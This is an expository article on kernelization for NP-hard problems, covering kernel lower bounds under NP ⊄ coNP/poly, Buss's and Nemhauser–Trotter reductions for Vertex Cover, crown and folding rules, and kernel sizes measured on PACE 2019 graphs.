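# Kernelization and the provable limits on compressing hard instances to a small core

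## Parameters, kernels and the assumption behind the lower bounds

Kernelization is a method of preprocessing for hard computational problems. A fast algorithm replaces a large instance of a problem with a smaller one, called the kernel, that has the same answer. The kernel's size is guaranteed to stay within a limit that depends only on the parameter, a chosen number attached to the input. The method arose within parameterized complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that Rodney Downey and Michael Fellows developed from the early 1990s on.

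Some problems have very small kernels. For many others, provably no fast algorithm can produce a small kernel unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. These results also matter outside the theory, because they bear on whether a large checking task can be shrunk to a core that a limited checker could inspect directly. A limited checker here is a person or a model that can read and reason about only a small object. The answer depends on exactly what a kernel guarantees.

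Researchers have tried out much of the theory on one problem, Vertex Cover. An instance consists of a number $k$ and a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some pairs of them. The problem is to decide whether $k$ vertices can touch every edge. For example, if the vertices are records in a database and each edge joins two records that contradict each other, the problem is to decide whether deleting $k$ records removes every contradiction.

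### Certificates for yes and certificates for no

Vertex Cover is a decision problem, meaning that every instance has the answer yes or no. An algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input length $n$. The class P contains the problems that polynomial-time algorithms solve. The class NP contains the problems whose yes-instances have certificates, which are strings of polynomial length that let a polynomial-time checker confirm a yes answer. For Vertex Cover, a list of the $k$ vertices is a certificate, since the checker can verify that every edge has an endpoint on the list.

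Vertex Cover is also NP-hard, which means that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time translation that turns its instances into instances of Vertex Cover with the same answers. A problem that is both in NP and NP-hard is called NP-complete. Satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether some setting of the variables makes a given logical formula true, is also NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for either problem would yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP, which hardly anyone expects.

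The class coNP consists of the complements of NP problems, so its yes-instances are the no-instances of problems in NP. One such problem asks whether a graph has no cover of size $k$, meaning no set of $k$ vertices that touches every edge. If the graph has $k+1$ edges no two of which share an endpoint, those edges certify that it has no such cover, because each needs its own vertex. This certificate does not always exist. A triangle, for example, has no cover of size one, but it also has no two disjoint edges. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every graph without a small cover, and most complexity theorists conjecture that there is none (NP ≠ coNP).

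### Why one bit is too much to ask

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can shorten every instance of an NP-hard problem, so good preprocessing cannot be defined as making every instance shorter. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm turned every instance above some constant length into an equivalent instance of the same problem that was at least one bit shorter. Repeated application would reduce an instance of length $n$ to constant length in at most $n$ rounds, each taking time polynomial in $n$, and a finite table would then give the answer. This would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

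In their survey *Kernelization*, Lokshtanov, Misra and Saurabh suggest that this short argument is why the mathematics of preprocessing was neglected for so long, even though programmers preprocess nearly everything. Classical complexity theory measures an instance only by its length, and no useful guarantee for preprocessing is possible under that measure.

This argument works only if the output is an instance of the same problem, because otherwise it can't be fed back into the reduction. Drucker (2012), in *New Limits to Classical and Quantum Instance Compression*, points out that even if P ≠ NP, SAT might have a fast reduction to shorter instances of a different problem, such as the halting problem (does a given program ever stop?). Ruling this out takes a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP and a cleverer proof.

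### Parameters, kernels and compressions

The way out is to attach to each instance a number $k$, the parameter, that measures something other than length. It may be the size of the solution one will accept, the number of variables in a formula, or some measure of how tangled a graph is. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if an algorithm solves it in time

$$f(k)\cdot n^c$$

for some constant $c$ and some computable function $f$. The function $f$ may grow horribly, but it depends on $k$ alone.

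Vertex Cover with $k$ as parameter is FPT. At least one endpoint of every edge must be in the cover, so a search-tree algorithm picks an edge and branches on which endpoint to include. Each branch deletes the chosen vertex and its edges, then continues with $k-1$. The tree has depth at most $k$ and at most $2^k$ branches, which gives a running time of $O(2^k n)$. *On Problems without Polynomial Kernels* (Bodlaender, Downey and colleagues, 2007) compares this with the $O(n^{k+1})$ time needed to try every set of $k$ vertices. With $k=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the first bound is about ten million steps and the second is $10^{44}$.

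A kernelization algorithm takes an instance $x$ with parameter $k$ and outputs, in time polynomial in the length of $x$ plus $k$, an instance $x'$ of the same problem with parameter $k'$, such that

- $(x',k')$ has the answer yes if and only if $(x,k)$ has;
- the length of $x'$ and the number $k'$ are both at most $g(k)$, for some computable function $g$.

The output is a kernel and $g$ is its size. If $g$ is a polynomial, the problem has a polynomial kernel. Early definitions also required $k' \le k$, on the view that preprocessing should not increase the parameter. Lokshtanov and colleagues note that later work dropped this requirement, mainly for the sake of the lower bounds.

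The one-bit argument does not apply to this definition, because an instance whose length is already below $g(k)$ may come back unchanged, so repeated applications of the algorithm need not shrink it further. The guarantee is that the output cannot stay large when $k$ is small.

A compression is the same as a kernelization except that its output may be an instance of a different problem. Harnik and Naor (2010), in *On the Compressibility of NP Instances and Cryptographic Applications*, put no restriction on the target problem, which may be much harder than the original. They require the output's length to be polynomial in the certificate length and in $\log m$, where $m$ is the length of the instance. The dependence on $\log m$ can be ignored, because if $\log m$ exceeds the certificate length, there are fewer than $m$ possible certificates and the algorithm can try them all. So when the parameter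 is the certificate length, this is compression to polynomial size. If the target problem is in NP and the original is NP-complete, translating the small instance back to the original problem increases its size at most polynomially and gives a polynomial kernel.

One of Harnik and Naor's examples shows how little of an instance needs to survive. Take $t$ numbers of $m$ bits each, with $m$ far larger than $t$, and ask whether some of them add up to a target $T$. Pick a random prime $P$ of roughly $2t+\log m$ bits and keep only the remainders of all the numbers, and of $T$, after division by $P$. These fill about $t(t+\log m)$ bits. Any selection that hit the target still hits it modulo $P$. A selection that missed the target by some amount $D$ can now appear to hit it only if $P$ divides $D$, and $D$ has so few large prime factors that this happens with probability at most $2^{-2t}$. There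 are $2^t$ selections, so the chance that any of them causes an error is at most $2^{-t}$. The original numbers are gone for good and nobody could reconstruct them, yet the yes or no is still there, almost surely. (A kernel in the strict sense allows no error and uses no randomness.)

### FPT problems are the problems with kernels

A decidable problem is FPT if and only if it has a kernel. Drucker traces this result to a 1997 paper by Fellows, Cai and colleagues, *Advice classes of parametrized tractability*. The proof of each direction takes only a few lines.

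If a decidable problem has a kernel of size $g(k)$, then it is FPT. We can compute the kernel in polynomial time and then solve it with any algorithm that decides the problem, however slow. The kernel's size depends only on $k$, so the time for this second step is bounded by a function of $k$, and the total is at most that function plus a polynomial in $n$. This argument requires the problem to be decidable. If the answer depends only on whether $k$ belongs to some undecidable set of numbers, then discarding everything except $k$ is a valid kernelization, but no algorithm solves the problem.

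For the converse, suppose that an algorithm $A$ solves the problem in at most $f(k)\cdot n^c$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the instance with $k$ counted in. Run $A$ with a clock and stop it after $n^{c+1}$ steps, which is a polynomial number. If $A$ has finished, the answer is known, and the kernelization algorithm outputs a fixed tiny yes-instance or a fixed tiny no-instance accordingly. If $A$ has not finished, then

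$$n^{c+1} < f(k)\cdot n^c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n < f(k).$$

The instance is already smaller than $f(k)$, so the algorithm outputs it unchanged as the kernel. This version of the proof, from the chapter *Kernelization and Fixed-Parameter Tractability*, has the small advantage that it doesn't require computing $f$.

This construction is a trick, because it does no preprocessing in the second case. For Vertex Cover it gives a kernel of size about $2^k$, so with $k=40$ any graph with a description shorter than about a trillion symbols may be returned unchanged. By contrast, some simple preprocessing rules due to Sam Buss leave at most $k^2 = 1{,}600$ edges, and better methods leave at most $2k = 80$ vertices.

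Asking whether a problem has a kernel is therefore the same as asking whether it is FPT. The more informative question is whether it has a kernel of polynomial size. Other thresholds are possible, and a linear kernel is better than one of size $k^{11}$. But a polynomial bound separates $k^2$ from $2^k$, and it stays polynomial under a change of encoding or a translation between NP-complete problems, either of which can turn $k$ into $k^3$.

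Bodlaender, Thomassé and Yeo (2008), in *Analysis of Data Reduction*, set out which conjecture excludes which kernel size. If an NP-hard problem had kernels of constant size, it could be solved in polynomial time by looking up the kernel's answer in a finite table, so P ≠ NP rules those kernels out. Researchers believe that problems hard for a class named W[1] are not FPT, and by the equivalence such problems would have no kernel of any size. The typical example is Clique, which asks whether a graph contains $k$ vertices that are all joined to one another. Other problems are FPT and have an exponential kernel but perhaps no polynomial one. An example is $k$-Path, which asks whether a graph contains a path of length $k$ that visits no vertex twice. W[1]-hardness cannot be used to rule out a polynomial kernel for a problem already known to be FPT, and nobody has found a way to do so from P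 ≠ NP alone. Bodlaender, Downey and colleagues did show, with no assumption at all, that some problems solvable in time $O(2^k n)$ have no kernel of size $2^{o(k)}$, so an FPT problem need not have a polynomial kernel. For $k$-Path and other problems that people had wanted to preprocess, the proofs need a new assumption.

### The standard assumption

The assumption also involves advice, a string of polynomial length that an algorithm receives along with its input. The string depends only on the input's length, and it need not be computable. All inputs of length $n$ share one string, which is too short to list the answers for all $2^n$ of them. It can still be very useful, for instance by supplying well-chosen examples. Complexity theorists mark advice by adding "/poly" to the name of a class. NP/poly thus contains the problems whose yes-instances have short certificates that a checker with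 advice can verify, and coNP/poly contains those whose no-instances do.

The standard assumption of the field is

$$\mathrm{NP} \not\subseteq \mathrm{coNP/poly}.$$

Exchanging yes and no throughout turns this assumption into the equivalent statement coNP ⊄ NP/poly, and papers use either form. For Vertex Cover, it means that no system of short certificates can prove, for every graph without a cover of size $k$, that no such cover exists, even if the checker gets a hint for each input length. The disjoint edges described above were an attempt at such a system, but it fails on the triangle.

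This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide Vertex Cover without certificates or hints, so the assumption fails. (Every problem in NP would then also have a kernel of constant size, which would make kernelization trivial.) But no one has proved that P ≠ NP implies the assumption, so it might be false even if P and NP differ. A lower bound that uses it is therefore somewhat less secure than one that needs only P ≠ NP.

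The usual reason to believe this assumption comes from the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes that starts with NP and coNP. An NP question has the form "is there a certificate such that a quick check succeeds?" On the second level two quantifiers alternate, as in "is there an $X$ such that for every $Y$ a quick check succeeds?" *On Kernelization with Access to NP-Oracles* (Molter and Zehavi, 2025) studies a relative of Vertex Cover that belongs to this level. The problem is to decide whether one can delete $h$ vertices so that no $q$ of the remaining ones are all joined to one another. With $q=2$ this is Vertex Cover. When $q$ is part of the input, a proposed set of deletions is no longer easy to check, because the checker has to rule out every possible group of $q$ vertices. Each higher level adds another quantifier. Complexity theorists believe that each level contains problems that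 the one below does not. If one level equals the next, all higher levels equal it too, and the hierarchy is said to collapse.

Chee Yap proved that if coNP is contained in NP/poly, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. Any question with four, ten or a hundred alternating quantifiers could then be restated with three. This is what "unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses" means in the titles and abstracts of many papers on kernels. Yap's theorem gives only one direction, but for a single bit of advice the converse holds too. Fortnow (2003), in *One Bit of Advice*, proved that coNP is contained in NP with one bit of advice if and only if the hierarchy collapses to D<sup>p</sup>, the class of problems where the answer is yes exactly when the answer to one NP question is yes and the answer to another is no.

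We have no proof that the hierarchy does not collapse. The evidence against a collapse is that nobody has found a general way to remove a quantifier from such questions, and that a collapse would be very strange. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, so it is unlikely to arrive soon. Every lower bound under this assumption is therefore conditional, and "has no polynomial kernel" is best read as "has none if the standard assumption holds".

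### The same answer, still unknown

Kernelization preserves an instance's answer but usually doesn't reveal it. Suppose that Buss's rules reduce a graph with a million vertices and $k=40$ to one with 1,500 edges. If the preprocessing was correct, both graphs have the same answer, but finding it still requires solving the same NP-hard problem on the smaller graph. The preprocessing gives the answer only when the rules happen to decide the case on their own.

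Unlike a kernel, a certificate has to be checked against the original graph. A list of 40 vertices is evidence that the answer is yes, and it is even shorter than the kernel, but checking it means going through every edge of that graph. A certificate also exists only for yes-instances.

If the preprocessing keeps the original names of the vertices, a cover of the small graph, together with the vertices that the rules had already forced into the cover, is a cover of the large graph. Harnik and Naor call this property witness-retrievability, and both of their compressions described so far (Vertex Cover and the sums modulo a prime) have it, but their definition of compression does not require it. The only certificate that the definition guarantees for a compressed yes-instance is the entire original instance together with its own certificate. The checker has to run the compression again and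 confirm that it produces the same short string, so this certificate is useless to a checker who can read only small objects.

Harnik and Naor accepted this because they wanted to store problems and solve them later. Their abstract describes keeping instances until a technological or algorithmic breakthrough, or just the passage of time, allows a solution. In some of their applications, nobody ever solves the compressed instance.

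### Where the questions came from

Preprocessing is much older than its theory. Lokshtanov and colleagues date rules for simplifying logical formulas to the 1950s. In the late 1990s Karsten Weihe studied how to choose railway stations for maintenance so that every train in Europe passes at least one of them. This covering problem is NP-hard, but he found that a simple reduction rule was enough to solve it efficiently. Parameterized complexity, already under way by then, offered a measure that could be used to prove theorems about this kind of success.

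Researchers then began to look for polynomial kernels and to compete to make them smaller. Philip (2014), in *Kernelization Lower Bounds*, reports that the best known kernel for Feedback Vertex Set, which asks for $k$ vertices whose removal leaves a graph without cycles, shrank from $O(k^{11})$ in 2006 to $O(k^3)$ in 2007 and $O(k^2)$ in 2009. Nobody could tell how far such improvements could go. For $k$-Path, which a technique from the 1990s solves in time $2^{O(k)} n^2\log n$, nobody had found a polynomial kernel at all.

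Bodlaender, Downey and colleagues report that before their work, the known methods gave only linear lower bounds on kernel size. For example, Vertex Cover has no kernel of size $1.36\,k$ unless P = NP, because such a kernel would contradict known limits on how well fast algorithms can approximate the smallest cover. A linear lower bound cannot show whether the smallest possible kernel has size $k^2$ or $2^k$. A 2007 survey of kernelization by Jiong Guo and Rolf Niedermeier listed polynomial lower bounds as a major open problem.

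Meanwhile the same question had come up in cryptography. Harnik and Naor, who first presented their work in 2006, asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm can turn a formula with $n$ variables and a huge number $m$ of clauses into one whose size is polynomial in $n$ and $\log m$, and which is satisfiable exactly when the first one is. The question is trivial for formulas with three literals per clause, because these have only about $n^3$ different clauses. Harnik and Naor hoped to find such an algorithm, because an errorless one would turn any one-way function (easy to compute, hard to invert) into a collision-resistant hash function, which shortens messages so that nobody can find two with the same output. Cryptographers had long wanted that construction, but they knew that methods that treat the one-way function as a black box cannot achieve it. A compression algorithm for SAT would have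 avoided this obstacle by working on the function's code.

Both groups arrived at the question of whether a fast algorithm can merge many formulas into a single short instance whose answer is yes exactly when at least one of the formulas is satisfiable. Harnik and Naor showed that even this would be enough for their hash functions. In their technical report of November 2007, Bodlaender, Downey and colleagues showed that a polynomial kernel for $k$-Path would make such merging possible, and conjectured that no such algorithm exists. The report already included a proof, privately communicated by Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam, that such an algorithm would refute the standard assumption.

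## Reduction rules for Vertex Cover and how far they shrink real graphs

Three short rules due to Sam Buss produce the Vertex Cover kernel with at most $k^2$ edges. Programmers have since added many other rules that give no size bound but often remove far more of a real graph.

### Buss's rules

A reduction rule is a polynomial-time step that turns an instance into another instance of the same problem. It is safe if both instances always have the same answer. Below, $k$ is the current budget, the number of vertices the cover may still use, and a vertex's degree is the number of edges that meet at it. The textbook *Parameterized Algorithms* presents Buss's rules roughly as follows.

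1. Delete every vertex that has no edges.
2. If a vertex has degree above $k$, put it in the cover, delete it together with its edges, and lower $k$ by one.
3. When neither of these steps applies any more, answer no if more than $k^2$ edges remain or if $k$ has fallen below zero.

Deleting a vertex without edges is safe because such a vertex covers nothing.

Taking a vertex $v$ of degree above $k$ is safe because every cover of size at most $k$ contains it. A cover that omits $v$ must contain all of its neighbors, and there are more than $k$ of them. Removing $v$ from a cover of size at most $k$ therefore leaves at most $k-1$ vertices, which cover every edge that remains after $v$ is deleted from the graph. Conversely, adding $v$ to a cover of size at most $k-1$ for the remaining graph gives a cover of size at most $k$ for the original graph.

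If every vertex has degree at most $k$, then $k$ vertices cover at most $k^2$ edges. A graph with more than $k^2$ edges therefore has no vertex cover of size $k$, so it is safe to answer no.

A graph with $k^2$ edges and no isolated vertices can have up to $2k^2$ vertices, so the algorithm also checks the number of vertices. If the graph has a cover of size $k$, every vertex outside the cover has a neighbour in it, and each of the $k$ cover vertices has at most $k$ neighbours, which gives at most $k^2+k$ vertices in total. The algorithm can answer no if it finds more, so any remaining graph has at most $k^2$ edges and $k^2+k$ vertices.

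A graph made of $k$ separate stars, each with a centre joined to $k$ leaves, meets both bounds exactly. It has $k^2$ edges and $k^2+k$ vertices, and the rules change nothing because no vertex has degree above $k$. With $k=40$, the kernel has 1,640 vertices, even though the 40 centres are an obvious solution.

The rules partly shrink a smaller graph, which consists of a centre joined to six leaves and a separate cycle of five vertices, for a total of 12 vertices and 11 edges. With $k=4$, the centre's degree of 6 exceeds the budget, so the rules take the centre and lower $k$ to 3. The leaves have lost their only edges and are removed, which leaves the cycle with a budget of 3. Every vertex in the cycle has degree 2, and its five edges are below the limit of $3^2=9$, so no rule applies. The answer is yes, because three vertices can cover the cycle, but the rules don't establish this.

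With $k=3$, the rules again put the centre in the cover and delete the leaves, so the cycle remains with a budget of 2. Its five edges exceed the limit of $2^2=4$, so the answer is no, and no search is needed.

With $k=6$, the preprocessing removes none of the 12 vertices because the centre's degree no longer exceeds the budget. The larger budget weakens the preprocessing even though it makes the question easier, since a cover of four vertices also fits within a budget of six.

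### A linear program that leaves 2k vertices

George Nemhauser and Leslie Trotter published the idea behind a smaller kernel in 1975. Give every vertex $v$ a number $x_v$, equal to 1 if $v$ is in the cover and 0 if it is not. Finding a smallest cover then means solving

$$\text{minimise } \sum_v x_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_u+x_v\ge 1 \text{ for every edge } uv.$$

This is as hard as before if the $x_v$ must be whole numbers. Allowing any value between 0 and 1 turns it into a linear program, which polynomial-time algorithms can solve. The change can lower the optimum but never raise it. For example, a vertex cover of a triangle needs two vertices, but assigning ½ to each vertex satisfies every constraint with a total of 1.5.

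One can always find an optimal solution that uses only the values 0, ½ and 1. To do so, we make a left and a right copy of every vertex, and for every edge $uv$ we join the left copy of $u$ to the right copy of $v$ and the left copy of $v$ to the right copy of $u$. This doubled graph is bipartite because every edge runs between left and right. By a theorem of Dénes Kőnig, the smallest cover of a bipartite graph has as many vertices as its largest matching has edges, where a matching is a set of edges that share no endpoints. Fast algorithms find both the cover and the matching. Setting $x_v$ to half the number of copies of $v$ in the cover gives the optimal solution.

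These values satisfy the constraints. Each edge $uv$ appears twice in the doubled graph, and the two appearances share no endpoint, so the cover contains at least two of the four copies of $u$ and $v$, which gives $x_u+x_v\ge 1$. No fractional solution has a smaller total. If both copies of each vertex are given its value in any fractional solution, the values at the two ends of every matching edge add up to at least 1, so twice the solution's total is at least the size of the matching. That equals the size of the cover, which is twice the total of the half-and-whole solution. Computing the half-and-whole solution takes $O(m\sqrt n)$ time for a graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges.

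Let $V_0$, $V_{1/2}$ and $V_1$ be the sets of vertices with values $0$, $1/2$ and $1$. The Nemhauser–Trotter theorem guarantees that some smallest cover contains every vertex in $V_1$ and none in $V_0$.

To prove it, we take any smallest cover $S^*$, remove its vertices of value 0 and add all vertices of value 1 that it lacks. The result $S$ is still a cover, because a vertex of value 0 can only have neighbours of value 1. Suppose $S$ were larger than $S^*$, so that we added more vertices than we removed. Then we could reduce the total of the linear program's solution by lowering each added vertex from 1 to ½ and raising each removed vertex from 0 to ½. The constraints would still hold, because if we lowered one endpoint of an edge, that endpoint is not in $S^*$, so the other one is, and every vertex of $S^*$ now has a value of at least ½. But no solution can have a smaller total than the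 optimal one, so $S$ is no larger than $S^*$.

This gives a reduction rule. If the optimal fractional total exceeds $k$, the answer is no, because no vertex cover can be smaller than that total. Otherwise, the rule puts all of $V_1$ in the cover, lowers $k$ by $|V_1|$, and deletes $V_0$, whose vertices have no edges left. The remaining vertices each have value ½ and their values sum to at most $k$, so there are at most $2k$ of them.

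In the worked graph, the centre gets the value 1, the leaves get 0 and the five cycle vertices get ½ each, for a total of 3.5. With $k=3$, the total exceeds the budget, so the answer is no. With $k=4$, the rule takes the centre and leaves the cycle with a budget of 3, just as Buss's rules did. The rule still takes the centre with $k=6$, where Buss's rules could not reduce the graph, because the linear program does not involve $k$.

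A kernel with few vertices can still take many bits to describe. A graph on $2k$ vertices can have close to $2k^2$ edges, and under the standard assumption no kernelization guarantees a size substantially below $k^2$ bits.

In practice, the choice among optimal solutions also affects how much the rule removes. For a single edge, the values ½ and ½ are optimal, and so are 1 and 0, but the rule removes nothing in the first case and everything in the second. *WeGotYouCovered* (Hespe, Lamm and colleagues, 2019) describes a Vertex Cover solver that avoids this problem by using an algorithm by Yoichi Iwata and colleagues to find an optimal solution with as few halves as possible.

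### Crowns

A crown decomposition allows the same kind of reduction without a linear program. It splits the vertices into a crown $C$, a head $H$ and a rest $R$. The crown is nonempty, no edge joins two crown vertices or connects the crown to the rest, and some matching pairs each head vertex with a different crown vertex. In the worked graph, the leaves form the crown, the centre is the head and the cycle is the rest.

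Including the whole head in the cover is safe. The matching consists of $|H|$ disjoint edges, so every cover contains at least $|H|$ vertices from the crown and head together. The head has exactly $|H|$ vertices and covers every edge that touches either set.

Every graph with more than $3k$ vertices and no isolated vertices has either $k+1$ disjoint edges, in which case the answer is no, or a crown decomposition. To find out which, we pick disjoint edges greedily until we can add no more. If we pick at most $k$ edges, they have at most $2k$ endpoints, so more than $k$ vertices remain. No edge joins two of the remaining vertices, because the greedy procedure would have picked it.

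The edges between outsiders and endpoints form a bipartite graph, so by Kőnig's theorem its largest matching and smallest cover have the same size. If that size exceeds $k$, the answer is again no. Otherwise, the cover must contain some endpoints, because a cover made only of outsiders would have to include all of them, and there are more than $k$. The endpoints in the cover form the head, and their partners in the matching form the crown. Each matching edge has only one end in the cover, so the partners lie outside it. All of their neighbours must therefore be in the cover, and hence in the head.

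Repeating this until at most $3k$ vertices remain gives a kernel. This bound is weaker than $2k$, but Hespe and colleagues cite experiments by Faisal Abu-Khzam and colleagues in which crown reductions worked as well as the linear program and were sometimes faster.

### Folding, and the way back to the whole graph

Practical solvers add rules that depend only on a vertex and its surroundings. If a vertex has a single neighbour, the solver adds that neighbour to the cover, since it covers their common edge and perhaps others. If a vertex $v$ has exactly two neighbours $u$ and $w$, and these are joined to each other, the solver adds $u$ and $w$, because any cover needs two vertices of that triangle and $v$ covers no edges outside it.

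If $v$ has exactly two neighbours, $u$ and $w$, and they are not joined by an edge, some smallest cover contains either $v$ but neither neighbour, or both neighbours but not $v$. The solver can postpone this choice by folding, which merges the three vertices into a new vertex $v'$ and lowers the budget by one. The new vertex inherits the edges from $u$ and $w$ to the rest of the graph.

Folding lets us finish reducing the worked graph. The cycle has vertices $v, u, a, b, w$, in order. Folding $v$ with its neighbours turns the cycle into a triangle on $v'$, $a$ and $b$ and lowers the budget from 3 to 2. The triangle rule, applied to $a$, then puts $v'$ and $b$ in the cover. This leaves an empty graph and uses exactly the remaining budget, so the answer is yes.

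To get a cover of the original graph, the solver undoes these steps in reverse order. Since $v'$ is in the cover, the solver replaces it with $u$ and $w$; if $v'$ were not in the cover, the solver would add $v$ instead. The cycle's cover is therefore $u$, $w$ and $b$, and adding the centre of the star gives a cover of four vertices. Undoing the linear program reduction is even simpler, because the solver only has to add all of $V_1$ to the kernel's cover.

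Figiel and Niedermeier's program in *There and Back Again* (2022) turns any vertex cover of the kernel, even one larger than necessary, into a cover of the whole graph. If the kernel's cover has three more vertices than necessary, the whole graph's cover has at most three more than necessary.

A checker can test the extended cover on the original graph without knowing which rules the solver used. A no answer can't be checked this way, because even a complete proof that the kernel has no cover within its budget settles the original question only if every reduction was correct. The checker has to trust the reductions unless the preprocessing also produces a machine-checkable proof.

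The organisers of PACE, a series of programming contests for parameterized algorithms, ran into this in 2019, when they asked for smallest vertex covers. According to *The PACE 2019 Parameterized Algorithms and Computational Experiments Challenge* (Dzulfikar, Fichte and Hecher, 2019), they did not formally check whether the submitted algorithms were provably optimal. They used only graphs whose smallest cover size they already knew, and compared the solvers' answers with those sizes. They disqualified one solver that had finished 31 of the 100 secret test graphs because it gave a wrong answer.

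The order in which a solver applies its rules can change what remains. Figiel and Niedermeier give an example with seven vertices, in which a middle triangle has a separate outer triangle attached at each of two corners. Applying the triangle rule at the third corner deletes the middle triangle and leaves two separate edges, to which the rule no longer applies. Applying it to the two outer triangles instead leaves a single vertex without edges. Figiel and Niedermeier therefore tried running rules backwards, which makes the graph slightly larger, and then reducing it again. This produced smaller kernels than the usual procedure on real networks from two public collections.

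### What the rules leave of real graphs

Takuya Akiba and Yoichi Iwata were the first to show how well reduction rules work for Vertex Cover on large, sparse networks. They solved graphs with millions of vertices within seconds by alternating many rules with branching, according to *Scalable Kernelization for Maximum Independent Sets* (2017). Much of the later work concerns independent sets, which are sets of vertices with no edges between them. The vertices outside any cover form an independent set, so a smallest cover leaves a largest independent set. Grossmann, Langedal and Schulz (2024) collect the rules for the version with weighted vertices in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Reduction Rules*. *Data Reductions for the Strong Maximum Independent Set Problem in Hypergraphs* (2026) deals with hypergraphs, whose edges may join more than two vertices.

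*A Reduction-Driven Local Search for the Generalized Independent Set Problem* (2025) reports kernel sizes for a variant of Independent Set in which a solution may ignore certain edges for a penalty. The reduction rules remove all 1,458 vertices of the graph bio-yeast and all 2,113 of tech-routers-rf. They leave 98 of the 3,031 vertices of web-edu and 282 of the 4,158 of ca-GrQc, a co-authorship network of physicists.

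Hespe and colleagues, who won PACE 2019, published the kernel size for all 200 test graphs, and these are still the fullest results for Vertex Cover itself. They used seven kinds of rule, including the linear program, folding and the rule for vertices with a single neighbour. In this selection from their results, the fifth column gives the guarantee of the Nemhauser–Trotter kernel when $k$ is the size of the smallest cover.

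| Graph | Vertices | Edges | Smallest cover | Guarantee $2k$ | Vertices left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 027 | 65,866 | 81,245 | 13,431 | 26,862 | 0 |
| 008 | 7,537 | 72,833 | 3,345 | 6,690 | 0 |
| 075 | 26,300 | 41,500 | 16,300 | 32,600 | 500 |
| 131 | 2,980 | 5,360 | 1,920 | 3,840 | 2,179 |
| 040 | 210 | 625 | 145 | 290 | 210 |
| 194 | 1,150 | 80,851 | 1,100 | 2,200 | 1,150 |

The rules solved 25 of the 200 graphs outright, and more than thirty others shrank from 26,300 vertices to 500. But nearly fifty graphs with about 200 vertices lost at most twelve each, and the rules left several dense graphs unchanged. The largest graph in the contest shrank from 138,141 vertices to 41,926, and the winning solver could not finish it in the half hour allowed.

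These proportions don't estimate what happens to a typical graph. Dzulfikar and colleagues ran the commercial solver Gurobi on 9,591 graphs. They dropped those that took less than a second, where reduction rules would probably have left little, and those that took more than six hours. They then sampled from the rest to get a chosen mix of easy, medium and hard graphs.

Reducing the graph first usually helps. Hespe and colleagues' search program solved 30 of the 100 public graphs in their original form and 68 when given the kernel. But it solved two graphs, 131 and 157, only in their original form. Both kernels had fewer vertices but more edges (6,951 instead of 5,360 for graph 131), because one of the rules adds edges when it merges alternatives. The winning solver therefore tried both the original graph and the kernel.

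The 2025 contest turned to Hitting Set and Dominating Set. Hitting Set asks for the fewest elements that include at least one from every set in a given collection, and Vertex Cover is the special case in which every set has two elements. Dominating Set asks for the fewest vertices such that every other vertex has a chosen neighbour. In *PACE Solver Description*, Fontan and Verger describe an entry that applies reductions before searching for good solutions. It came first in the heuristic track for Dominating Set and second in the one for Hitting Set.

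UzL, the program that won the exact track for Hitting Set, also begins with reductions. For example, if a set has only one element, UzL takes that element, and if one set contains another, it drops the larger. *Optimization Techniques for Solving the Minimum Red–Blue Separating Set Problem* (2026) tested UzL on finding the fewest words that distinguish every human-written text in a collection from every AI-written one. Each pair of human and AI texts gives a set of the words that separate them. In six of ten variant instances, some pair had only one separating word, so UzL could select that word immediately, and the instance shrank considerably before any search. In the standard instances the sets are long, and such rules should, according to the paper, leave nearly all of the 10,800 to 72,750 sets in place.

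### Why the bounds predict so little

A kernel bound is useful when $k$ is much smaller than the graph. This was not true of any PACE graph that Hespe and colleagues' programs solved, since the smallest cover always contained at least 19 percent of the vertices. For graph 027, Buss's bound allows 180 million edges, but the original graph had only 81,245. The $2k$ bound on vertices is better, but it still allows 26,862 vertices, while the reduction rules left none.

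For graph 075, even the guarantee of $2k$ vertices is larger than the graph, probably because the graph was translated from a logical formula, as were 8,329 of the 9,591 graphs in the original pool. The standard translation turns a formula with $p$ variables and $q$ clauses of three literals into a graph with $2p+3q$ vertices and $p+6q$ edges, and the formula is satisfiable exactly when the graph has a cover of size $p+2q$. For a cover of that size, the Nemhauser–Trotter bound is $2p+4q$, which always exceeds the number of vertices, so it does not guarantee any shrinkage for graphs made this way.

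Some of these graphs still shrink enormously. Only 2 percent of graph 075 survived, compared with 73 percent of graph 131. The numbers for graph 075 exactly fit a formula with 3,700 variables and 6,300 clauses. Much of that graph was probably padding, such as the extra variables that come from breaking long clauses into clauses of three. The numbers for graph 131 exactly fit a formula with 200 variables and 860 clauses, which matches a well-known set of random formulas in SATlib, one of the collections that the organisers drew on. Random formulas have little structure for a rule to exploit.

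Another reason for the mismatch is that the rules that account for most of the shrinking often don't, by themselves, bound the size of the reduced graph. If three vertices are each joined to the same thousand others, those three form a cover, but every vertex has degree 3 or 1,000, so neither the single-neighbour rule nor folding applies. The same holds with any larger number in place of the thousand, so these two rules alone give no kernel. Buss's rules solve this graph immediately, but they do nothing on the $k$ separate stars, which the single-neighbour rule solves completely.

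Density is a poor predictor too. The rules removed all of graph 008, whose vertices have 19 neighbours on average, but removed no vertices from graph 040, where the average is six. *Accelerating Local Search for the Maximum Independent Set Problem* (2016) correctly attributes the kernel's size entirely to the structure of the input graph. But nobody has a simple measure of that structure that predicts how much will remain, so the practical way to find out is to run the rules.

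A small kernel may also be harder to solve than a large graph. Graph 128 and more than thirty others each shrank to 500 vertices and 3,000 edges, but graph 128 was the only one of them that the winning solver failed to finish. Graph 016 has just 153 vertices and 802 edges, and the rules removed nothing from it. None of the five programs that Hespe and colleagues tested solved it within half an hour, although its place in the organisers' ranking means that Gurobi had solved it in less than five minutes.

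## Kernels from sunflowers, linear algebra, matroids and replaceable subgraphs

Buss's rule for vertices of high degree has a counterpart for $d$-Hitting Set, the problem of deciding whether $k$ elements can hit every set when each set has $d$ elements. Vertex Cover is the case $d=2$.

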